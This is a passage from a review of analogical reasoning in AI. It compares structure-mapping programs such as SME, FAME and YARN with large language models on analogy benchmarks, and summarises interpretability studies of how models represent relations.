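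Because the search keeps 20 candidates at a time, a poor first choice does less damage than in SME's greedy merge.

On 80 four-term analogies, FAME found the right pairing for 85% of the near ones and 77.5% of the far ones. Three experts then added more entities to 36 of the far analogies, and FAME mapped 77.8% of these completely correctly, where random guessing would average 13.1%. Without GPT-3 as a source, FAME's scores fell to 57.5% on the near analogies, 50% on the far ones and 66.7% on the expanded ones. GPT-3.5 on its own did slightly better than FAME on the four-term analogies, which were available on the web, but got only 44% or 58% of the expanded ones right, depending on the prompt format.

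FAME also solved nine of the ten problems given to 304 volunteers, who averaged 70.2%. The problem people found hardest compared water with heat, with five entities on each side. Only 35.5% got it right, and 15% paired water with temperature and pressure with heat. The volunteers were recruited on social media and offered only a chance to win a voucher, so some may not have tried very hard.

FAME can also suggest a missing entity. For example, the base might contain Newton, gravity, the sun and the Earth, while the target contains only electricity, the nucleus and the electron. SME would leave a placeholder for Newton's counterpart, whereas FAME searches its sources for people who discovered electricity, so it can only find an answer that somebody has already written down.

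FAME's errors often came from its similarity measure. "Produce" and "is produced by" have similar embeddings, although they reverse the roles of the two entities. FAME also handles only relations between two entities. On 101 analogies from Chinese civil service exams, it found the right mapping 68.3% of the time, and about three-quarters of its errors involved relations it could not represent. For example, "military doctor" combines "soldier" and "doctor", a relation among three terms.

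### From stories to events

Stories do not come with a list of entities to map. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, describe a system called YARN that takes plain text. Given one story and several candidates, it chooses the candidate that is most analogous. An LLM first splits each story into short phrases, each about one event, and puts them in order of time. It then describes the events at four levels:

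- **Conceptual:** a phrase of a word or two for what happened, without names or other details.
- **Evaluative:** whether the event is a state, an action or an outcome, and whether it is good, bad or neutral for the main character. A bad state is a "struggle", for example, and a good outcome is a "gain".
- **Narrative arc:** the part of the story the event belongs to, out of background, main event, challenge, action and conclusion.
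- **Stage:** one phrase for all the events in the same part of the story.

One of the stories is about Johnny, whose boss gives him a raise for working hard. The LLM's descriptions include the following:

| Level | He has too many projects | He feels stressed | He goes on working hard | His boss offers him a raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | tasks workload | emotion stress | work dedication | work reward |
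| Evaluative | struggle | struggle | effort | gain |
| Narrative arc | main event | challenge | action | conclusion |
| Stage | work overload | stress from workload | persistent effort and completion | reward for dedication |

A separate program with no LLM in it does the mapping. It takes two events p and q from one story and two events p′ and q′ from the other, and scores the proposal that p corresponds to p′ and q to q′:

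score = ½ [cos(p, p′) + cos(q, q′)]

Each cosine compares the embeddings of two phrases, which may be the events or their conceptual or stage descriptions. The average can also include cosines between evaluative or narrative arc labels, so that a struggle matches another struggle better than it matches a gain. The program sorts the proposals by score, starts with the best, and adds each later one that keeps the mapping one-to-one. It repeats this starting from the next one or two proposals and keeps the mapping with the highest total score.

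Although the program scores events two at a time, nothing in the formula measures how the two events in a story are related. It only averages how much each event resembles its partner. If n events have partners and the program counts every pair of them, the total is

(n − 1)/2 × (the sum of the similarities between partners)

so the best mapping is simply the one whose partners are most alike. (The program lists each pair of events in order, so their order may also have some effect.) FAME's score, by contrast, compares the relation between two entities with the relation between their partners.

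The total also favours longer stories. Five matched events form 10 pairs, so an average similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5. Four matched events form 6 pairs, so even a higher average of 0.7 gives 6 × 0.7 = 4.2.

### The two story tests

Khojasteh and colleagues tested YARN on two collections of stories. StoryAnalogy-MCQ has 360 four-choice questions about stories of one or two sentences. Analogical Reasoning on Narratives (ARN) has 1,096 two-choice questions about stories roughly four times as long. The ARN stories are based on proverbs, and two stories count as analogous if they convey the same message.

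ARN separates surface similarity from analogy. Each answer, right or wrong, can be near (on the same topic as the original story) or far (on a different topic). In the hardest questions, the right answer is far and the wrong one is near. In one of these, the original story is about trouble at work that ends in a reward. The wrong answer is also about trouble at work but ends in a rejection, while the right answer is about a couple whose relationship survives hard times.

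The researchers used two LLMs, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each table cell gives the accuracy with Qwen, then with Llama. For the rows for the LLMs alone, the researchers gave the same models the list of events and asked them to do the matching themselves and choose an answer.

| Method | Four-option questions | ARN, right answer near | ARN, right answer far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
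| LLM alone, answering directly | 37%, 23% | 52%, 76% | 52%, 42% |
| LLM alone, reasoning step by step | 41%, 28% | 79%, 75% | 42%, 41% |
| Mapping raw events | 17%, 16% | 67%, 66% | 24%, 20% |
| Mapping conceptual phrases | 41%, 42% | 67%, 64% | 46%, 46% |
| Conceptual phrases with evaluative labels | 46%, 45% | 63%, 62% | 47%, 45% |
| Mapping stage phrases | 29%, 24% | 69%, 73% | 40%, 36% |
| Stage phrases with narrative arc labels | 30%, 27% | 62%, 65% | 45%, 43% |

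Mapping raw events did worse than guessing on the four-option questions and on far analogies. Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so the program systematically preferred the wrong story on the same topic and got only 24% right with two options. Replacing the events with conceptual phrases removed much of this bias and roughly doubled the scores for far analogies.

But even the best of these scores for far analogies, 47%, is below the 50% expected from guessing. The gain on the four-option questions is more impressive, at 46% against 41% for Qwen alone and 45% against 28% for Llama alone. Yet the LLMs did better without the instruction to match events. When Qwen read the full text and judged which stories had the same message, it got 44% on the four-option questions, almost as much as the best version of YARN. On near analogies it got 88%, well above any version of YARN in the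 table.

One version of YARN did beat guessing in all four categories of ARN questions. The LLM used the descriptions it had already produced to condense each whole story into one phrase. This worked with Qwen whether the program compared the phrases by cosine similarity or the LLM chose between them, and with Llama when the LLM reasoned step by step. This is good evidence that abstraction helps with far analogies, but it involves no mapping, since each story is a single phrase.

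### Where the errors came from

Khojasteh and colleagues traced errors to each part of the process. The LLMs sometimes left out events or invented them. Some descriptions stayed too close to the wording, as when "their second anniversary is tomorrow" became "relationship anniversary" instead of something like a success. Others missed the point of an event, as when a joke Lily told to overcome a difficulty became "message speech". The LLMs also often mistook states for outcomes, since telling them apart depends on knowing what caused what. The mapper rated "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work", which share most of their words, as highly similar.

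The tests cause some of the errors. On the four-option questions, similar sentence structure can reveal the answer. For example, one story begins "The judge made a sentence for the crime", and its analogue begins "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease". In a preliminary experiment, the researchers converted the stories into graphs of who did what to whom and counted the changes needed to turn one graph into another. This method scored about 60%, above YARN's 46%, but did worse on ARN. They concluded that the four-option test relies heavily on grammar.

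In ARN, two stories can convey the same message through opposite events, as in one pair where the first story is about unfaithful children and the second is about faithful ones. Matching similar events would not find this analogy. In a preliminary test, a different kind of model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, scored 60% on the hardest questions, higher than anything else the researchers tried.

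### Larger models

Both LLMs have about 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. A stronger model would probably extract events more reliably and make fewer mistakes about causes. FAME's results support this, since its most valuable source was GPT-3, which is now several generations old. But even with a better extractor, the mapper would still compare phrases by cosine similarity and ignore the connections between events.

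A larger model could also write descriptions that SME accepts, including statements of cause. In a preliminary attempt, Khojasteh and colleagues had LLMs write stories in a formal logic. The results were well formed, but the researchers could not find a way to express the higher-level meaning of the events.

Other researchers leave the mapping to the LLM as well. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) includes prompts for extracting an analogy from a research paper or from a solution that an LLM has proposed. The model is instructed to pair objects by function instead of surface similarity, give a reason for each pair, and then list the relations that the two fields share. This is close to Gentner's theory in outline, but a prompt can only request consistent correspondences, whereas SME guarantees them.

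### Is the mapping still structural?

Donvito and Lieto propose four tests for whether a program implements Gentner's theory or merely produces similar results. It should enforce one-to-one correspondences and parallel connectivity, prefer connected systems of relations, and draw new inferences about the target. LRME, FAME and YARN all enforce one-to-one correspondences. On the others, they fall short of SME to different degrees:

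| Program | Compares relations between items | Matches relations between statements | Proposes new facts about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | Yes, if the predicates are identical | Yes | Yes |
| LRME | Yes, by phrase counts | No | No |
| Probabilistic analogical mapping | Yes, by learned relations | No | No |
| FAME | Yes, by cosine | No | Only a missing entity |
| YARN | No | No | No |

A mapping can be just as structural without identical predicates. Gentner required them partly because a looser rule would need its own account of similarity, which a measure learned from text supplies, at least in practice. The measure must respect the order of the arguments. LRME's patterns distinguish "X centered Y" from "Y centered X", but an embedding that places "produce" and "is produced by" close together can pair the producer with the product.

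Losing higher-order relations matters more. LRME and FAME can partly make up for it by treating events and quantities as items. If "pressure" and "flow" are both in the list, "pressure drives flow" becomes an ordinary relation between two words, and it can match the relation between temperature and heat flow. But in SME's description, a *difference* in pressure between two vessels causes a flow from one to the other. That statement connects several objects at once, and without it a program cannot infer that heat flows from the hotter object to the colder one.

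Khojasteh and colleagues expect YARN's descriptions to carry the structure that its formula leaves out. They are partly right, because calling an event a "gain" implies that something earlier led to it. But the label applies to one event, so in Gentner's terms it is an attribute, and it does not record what led to the gain. For example, one man might work hard, tell his boss about it and get a raise, while another works hard, buys a lottery ticket and wins. Both stories could be labeled "effort", "neutral action" and "gain", in that order, although hard work caused only the first man's gain. SME would need a CAUSE statement to represent that difference.

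## Do large language models reason by mapping structure?

Systems such as FAME use a large language model (LLM) to supply material for a separate mapping program. An LLM can also answer an analogy question directly, without a built-in mapper. Its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it aligns relations. It might answer correctly because the answer was in its training text, or because the correct option shares more wording with the question. It might also align the relations properly but answer incorrectly because it misread the facts.

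### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on tasks for which the model had no special training. They invented one of the tasks for the study, so the answers could not have been on the web. It uses grids of digits with a missing cell, such as

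```
[2] [3] [4]
[3] [4] [5]
[4] [5] [ ]
```

where the answer is 6. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students, though the best student solved every grid. It also beat the student average on letter-string problems like Copycat's, and matched or beat people on three of four collections of four-term analogies. The types of letter-string problem that were hard for people tended to be hard for GPT-3 as well (correlation 0.70).

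The students were clearly better than GPT-3 on stories. The researchers used 18 sets from the experiments by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus. In each set, two candidate stories share an original story's main events, but only one also shares its causes. When the candidates had different characters from the original, GPT-3 was not reliably better than guessing, while 15 of the 54 students chose correctly on every trial.

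Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on the problem of the doctor and the tumour. Without any story to draw on, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. Given the story of the general and the fortress, it proposed several weak rays from different directions, and it matched the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 suggested the injection again until they told it to consider the stories. Gick and Holyoak's students had needed the same hint. But psychologists have written about this problem for decades, so the general's story may have cued a solution from the training text.

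In a children's puzzle about moving gumballs to a bowl out of reach, GPT-3 listed the main correspondences with a similar story but couldn't turn them into a workable plan. Webb and colleagues attributed this to GPT-3's poor grasp of physics. They left open whether GPT-3 performed anything like the mapping in Gentner's theory.

### Changing the alphabet

Someone who solves letter-string problems by their relations should be able to solve them in an unfamiliar alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on 263 people and three GPT models. They moved some of the letters in the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and showed the new order with each problem. They also discuss this item, which uses an alphabet from an earlier test by Damian Hodel and Jevin West:

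```
Part of the alphabet, with each letter's position:

6   7   8   9   10   ...   21  22  23  24  25
b   f   z   t   n    ...   p   d   i   c   s

The problem:

b f z t  →  b f z n
p d i c  →  ?
```

In this alphabet, b, f, z, t and n are consecutive, so the change replaces the last letter with its successor. The letters p, d, i, c and s are also consecutive, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who took the rule to be "replace the last letter with n" would answer p d i n, and one who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d. In Gentner's notation, the solver has to match NEXT(t, n) with NEXT(c, s). The matching is easy, but the solver first has to find both statements in a list of 26 letters.

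On the simplest problems, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger. On problems that also required three adaptations of the rule, such as applying it to groups of letters or to a reversed string, people got 26% right and the models between 8% and 20%.

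Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit grids, either by moving the missing cell away from the bottom right corner or by replacing the digits with symbols:

| | Original grids | Missing cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (each) | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Replacing the numbers in the grids with symbols made almost no difference to the models' accuracy, so the models had not just learned patterns of familiar numbers. But moving the gap lowered their accuracy by 33 percentage points, even though the rules of a grid are the same wherever the gap is.

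On the 18 story sets, GPT-4 chose the correct story every time it came first and 72% of the time it came second. People scored 78% either way. Lewis and Mitchell had noticed that the correct story often followed the original story sentence by sentence, while the wrong one did not. When they reworded the correct stories to remove this clue, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people from 78% to 70%. With only 18 sets, GPT-4's larger drop could easily be due to chance.

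### Was it only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets test counting, because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and that LLMs count badly. They compared GPT-4 with a version that could write and run code. For the item above, the code would convert b f z t → b f z n into 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, raise the last number of 21 22 23 24 to 25, and convert 25 back into s.

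Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people. With code, which nobody had told it to use, it did about as well as people, getting 70 of 120 problems right. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so the problems are unlikely to have been in its training text.

Many of the errors were also reasonable. For instance, the same alphabet begins x y l k w and later has j r q a h in a row. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the task is to change h r q a j in the same way. Sorting the letters by this alphabet gives j r q a h, the expected answer. But the first change also swaps the second and fourth letters, and doing the same to the other string gives h a q r j. Of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found among people's errors.

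The comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers told the plain version of GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Some of the improvement may have come from working step by step and not from counting.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that the problems don't require counting. To get p d i s, a solver only has to find c in the list and read the next letter. GPT-4 could do this, since it was right every time they asked it for the next letter in an altered alphabet. This is a good reply to the claim that solvers need positions, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had everything it needed to solve the analogies. The check told GPT-4 which relation to use, whereas in the analogy the solver has to notice that n is the successor of t. A model that missed this would have failed to describe the first pair properly, much as the Structure-Mapping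 Engine (SME) fails when someone writes a difference in temperature as HOTTER-THAN.

Counting also doesn't explain the grid results, because GPT-4 could locate the missing cell in all nine positions but did badly when the cell moved. It doesn't explain why the order of two stories would matter either. In the 2025 encyclopedia entry, Gentner treats Lewis and Mitchell's results as undermining the claim that GPT models reason by analogy, but adds that the area is developing rapidly.

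### Words and symbols

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, wrote problems that connect words with strings of symbols:

```
square     =>  C C C
rectangle  =>  c c c
circle     =>  C C
oval       =>  ?
```

A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle. Stretching corresponds to lower case, so the answer is c c. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama-405B did not do significantly worse on such problems than students at Brown University.

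The researchers then shuffled the rows, so that the rectangle came first and the square third. People did just as well, but all three models did much worse. The change is revealing because the rows in their original order form a four-term analogy, where position alone shows that square goes with circle and rectangle with oval. After shuffling, the solver has to work out the mapping.

A harder version used more pairs, in a mixed order:

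```
pants  =>  H # H        head   =>  M
glove  =>  X # X        shirt  =>  V # V
torso  =>  V            hat    =>  ?
foot   =>  Z
```

A shirt covers the torso and a hat covers the head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols could narrow the answer to four possibilities and guess correctly a quarter of the time. People and Claude 3 got about 70%, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B got about 35%. The models' failures therefore did not all have the same cause, and at least one model could find correspondences that were not based on position.

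The models were also easily misled by irrelevant words. When the words were unrelated, as in banana, fireplace, bean and plug, a solver could ignore them and complete the pattern of symbols. People mostly did this, and their scores fell about 15 percentage points from the original problems. GPT-4's score fell about 60 points and Claude 3's about 50, although both models did well when they saw the symbols alone.

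In another study, the symbols depended on what the words meant. A horse and a cat each became four asterisks, an ant became six exclamation marks and a chicken two. The number of symbols was the number of legs, and asterisks marked mammals, so a human became two asterisks. The best model did at least as well as people in every version, and better when it had to combine two properties. SME could solve such a problem only if somebody first chose, from everything known about a horse, its number of legs and the fact that it is a mammal. The model chose the relevant properties itself, which Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had considered the hard part of analogy.

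Musker and colleagues conclude that LLMs show how general learning from text could produce analogical reasoning, but that they probably don't reason by analogy the way people do.

### Story by story

*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on each of the 18 story sets, because two solvers with the same average can find different problems hard. In one set, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office in revenge after learning that he has raised his own salary but won't raise the teachers' pay. In the analogous story, a captain goes on holiday but keeps his crew on board, and a sailor called McGhee blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the non-analogous story, McGhee tries to blow up the cabin out of impatience, and the captain announces his holiday afterwards. The two McGhee stories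 have almost the same characters and events but different causes.

Each model answered every question 100 times, with the correct story first in half of those trials. Inani and colleagues also tried asking the model to write itself hints before choosing.

| | Plain question | With the model's own hints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65% | 75% |
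| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 85% | 92% |

The larger models reached or passed the human average, but the models' accuracy on individual sets did not reliably correlate with people's. Of eight combinations of model and question, only GPT-4o-mini with the plain question showed a significant correlation (0.53), which could well be chance. The most accurate models also made few errors, which left little variation to correlate.

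Inani and colleagues tested a simpler method. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into an embedding, then chose the candidate closest to the original. This method got 78% right, only seven points below people, without comparing causes. A score in the eighties on these stories is therefore weak evidence of structural mapping, in people or in models.

### Grid puzzles and newer models

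The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual analogy puzzles. A few pairs of coloured grids show a transformation, such as a rotation, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. In a study that Donvito and Lieto summarise, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 solved fewer than four of 40 puzzles, while the median person solved 15. People solved 25 to 27 when they had a symbolic language for writing down their steps, which suggests that a good vocabulary helps people as it helps the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME).

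Those two models date from 2023 and the others in these comparisons from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, a step that Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out of their tests. In May 2026, Donvito and Lieto wrote that they knew of no systematic assessment of recent systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. In the older tests, larger models did better on the stories and on Musker and colleagues' basic problems.

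### Finding the relation inside a model

Some researchers study a model's internal activity because its answers alone can't show how it reached them. An LLM splits text into pieces called *tokens* and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called *attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can block this transfer, read out what the activity at a token represents, or replace that activity and see whether the answer changes.

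Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, did all three with open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. One of their analogies is "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which the model should complete with George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts and could not find the answer without the first pair. They then compared cases that it got right with cases that it got wrong:

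1. **Blocking.** They stopped the last token from taking in information from one part of the sentence at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer.
2. **Reading out.** They converted the activity at those words into a description. Facts about the person or the book were present whether the answer was right or wrong. The relation, "author of", was present much more often when the answer was right.
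3. **Repairing.** In the wrong cases, they replaced the first pair with one that had worked for another analogy with the same relation. This corrected up to 38.4% of the errors. In the remaining cases they copied the activity at the second name to the word "as", which corrected up to 38.1% of those.

Together, the two repairs corrected 62% of one model's errors, though the researchers chose the layers that gave the largest gain. The second repair suggests that a model can have the information it needs at the first pair and still fail to apply it to the second pair. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly find it easy to apply a relation once they have identified it.

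This is good evidence that these models use something like a relation, rather than just producing a word related to "1984". It is weaker evidence about mapping, because the sentence already fixes which items correspond.

### Matching words between stories

Lee and colleagues also looked for correspondences between stories. They compared the internal activity at each token of one story with that at each token of the other, and counted pairs in which each token was the other's closest match. Suppose that one story is about pipes bringing water to a house, the other is about airways bringing air to the lungs, and the similarities (invented here) are as follows:

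| | air | airways | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **pipes** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **house** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's closest match, and so are "house" and "lungs". The closest match for "pipes" is "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "pipes" has no mutual match. The score is the number of mutual matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story, here 2/3.

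When the models chose the right story, this score was higher for the analogous story than for a distractor with similar wording, especially in the middle layers. When they chose wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of structural alignment.

The score does not quite establish that. A token can have only one mutual best match (apart from ties), so the one-to-one correspondences come from the way the researchers count and not necessarily from the model. The score also compares tokens one at a time, so it can't test parallel connectivity, such as whether "pipes bring water" is matched with "airways bring air". The researchers did not change the alignment to see whether the answer changed, so better alignment may accompany correct answers without causing them.

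### A mechanism that resembles variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something closer to a mapping in Llama3-70B. They studied how the model works out abstract rules. A typical problem of this kind is "mat sun sun, cup pen ?", where the first three words follow the pattern ABB and the answer is "pen". They describe three stages:

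1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* convert each word into a variable according to how it relates to the other words. "Mat" becomes A and "sun" becomes B.
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work out which variable comes next.
3. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that currently stands for that variable.

"Mat" and "cup" then correspond because both fill the role A, whatever the words mean, as objects correspond by role in Gentner's theory. But the relation here is only sameness between words, and no higher-order relation connects it with others.

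Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked when such a mechanism develops. (Taylor Webb, who led the GPT-3 study, is an author of both papers.) They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, and tested whether each network used variables by changing its activity at the third word of the example. If ê_A is the average activity there for ABA examples and ê_B the average for ABB examples, they replaced the activity z with

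z − ê_A + ê_B

A network that relies on the variable should now answer as if the rule were ABB, although the words have not changed. The *flip rate* is the share of answers that switch this way.

Networks trained with two rules and a vocabulary of 100 words solved new problems, but their flip rate was only 5%, so they were getting the right answers in some other way. The flip rate was 95% with ten rules, and close to 100% with two rules and at least 500 words. More varied training data therefore led to the mechanism. Networks with small vocabularies also developed it if training continued long after they had learned the task.

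The researchers then tested whether networks had learned the rule or only associations. In some training sets, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could succeed by remembering which words belonged where. At test time, the researchers reversed the roles. Networks with the small vocabulary failed, but those with a larger one still answered correctly.

Webb and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the design of attention might explain GPT-3's abilities, because attention compares items for similarity and lets one representation refer to another. Li and Webb's results suggest that this design isn't necessary, because the mechanism appeared in networks with those features altered and in a simpler kind of network without attention. But these small networks learned only one narrow task and used a different method in place of Llama3-70B's last two stages,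 so they are an imperfect guide to how large models work.

### Scoring the models against the theory

Donvito and Lieto compared LLMs directly with the theory's constraints. They gave each kind of system 1 or 0 for each feature, depending on whether they judged that it had the feature, and weighted the features by importance:

| Feature | Weight | SME | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
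| Parallel connectivity | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Systematicity | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| New inferences about the target | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two features of a rival theory of metaphor | 0.4 in total | 0 | 0 |
| **Structural score** | | **0.6** | **0.1** |

The gap is large, but the LLMs' marks rest on published studies of models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and those studies were not designed to test these constraints. Part of the evidence against one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity is that models change their answers when someone rewords the question or adds distractors. This shows instability, but a model could use a different one-to-one mapping each time. Donvito and Lieto also mention a collection of more than 400 scientific analogies, on which GPT-4 often chose options that break the structure. This evidence is more direct, but it covers only the options GPT-4 chose, not the correspondences behind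 its choices.

Donvito and Lieto also use two standards for their marks. They give LLMs credit for new inferences because the models behave as if they drew them, even though they say that LLMs build no explicit mapping. For the other three features, a 0 means that the mechanism seems to be missing. They give systematicity a 0 even though they write that it "remains open to debate". The ranking did not change when they varied the weights by 30%. It is much more sensitive to the marks, since a 1 for systematicity alone would raise the LLMs' score from 0.1 to 0.4.

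### Telling mapping from association

A model that works by association chooses whatever is closest in meaning or appears most often in similar text. Its answers should change when the wording changes, but change little when only the relations do. A model that maps structure should do the reverse. Lewis and Mitchell changed the surface and kept the relations. A full test would also keep the words and characters and change who did what to whom, or what caused what, as the two stories about McGhee nearly do.

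The human experiments on the theory's constraints suggest more specific tests:

| Constraint | Material | Answers that would indicate mapping |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping | Krawczyk, Holyoak and Hummel's invented creatures, some of which can correspond to either of two others | The model may name both partners, but never combines behaviour from both in one prediction |
| Parallel connectivity | Two statements of the same relation, with the roles reversed in one | The correspondences reverse too, even if this pairs things that look less alike |
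| Systematicity | Clement and Gentner's Tams and robots | The model predicts the fact whose cause matches, and switches when the researchers exchange the causes |

Tests with new worlds and creatures would be better than tests with the published ones, which may be in the model's training text. Each test also needs a control in which the model sees only the target, because some people predicted the right fact without reading about the Tams.

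A model is better judged by how much its answers change when only the relations change. Requiring it to ignore surface similarity completely would be too strict, since Markman and Gentner found with their drawings that people don't do so either. A test of this kind would also need to check that a program comparing only embeddings scores no better than chance, a check the 18 stories fail.
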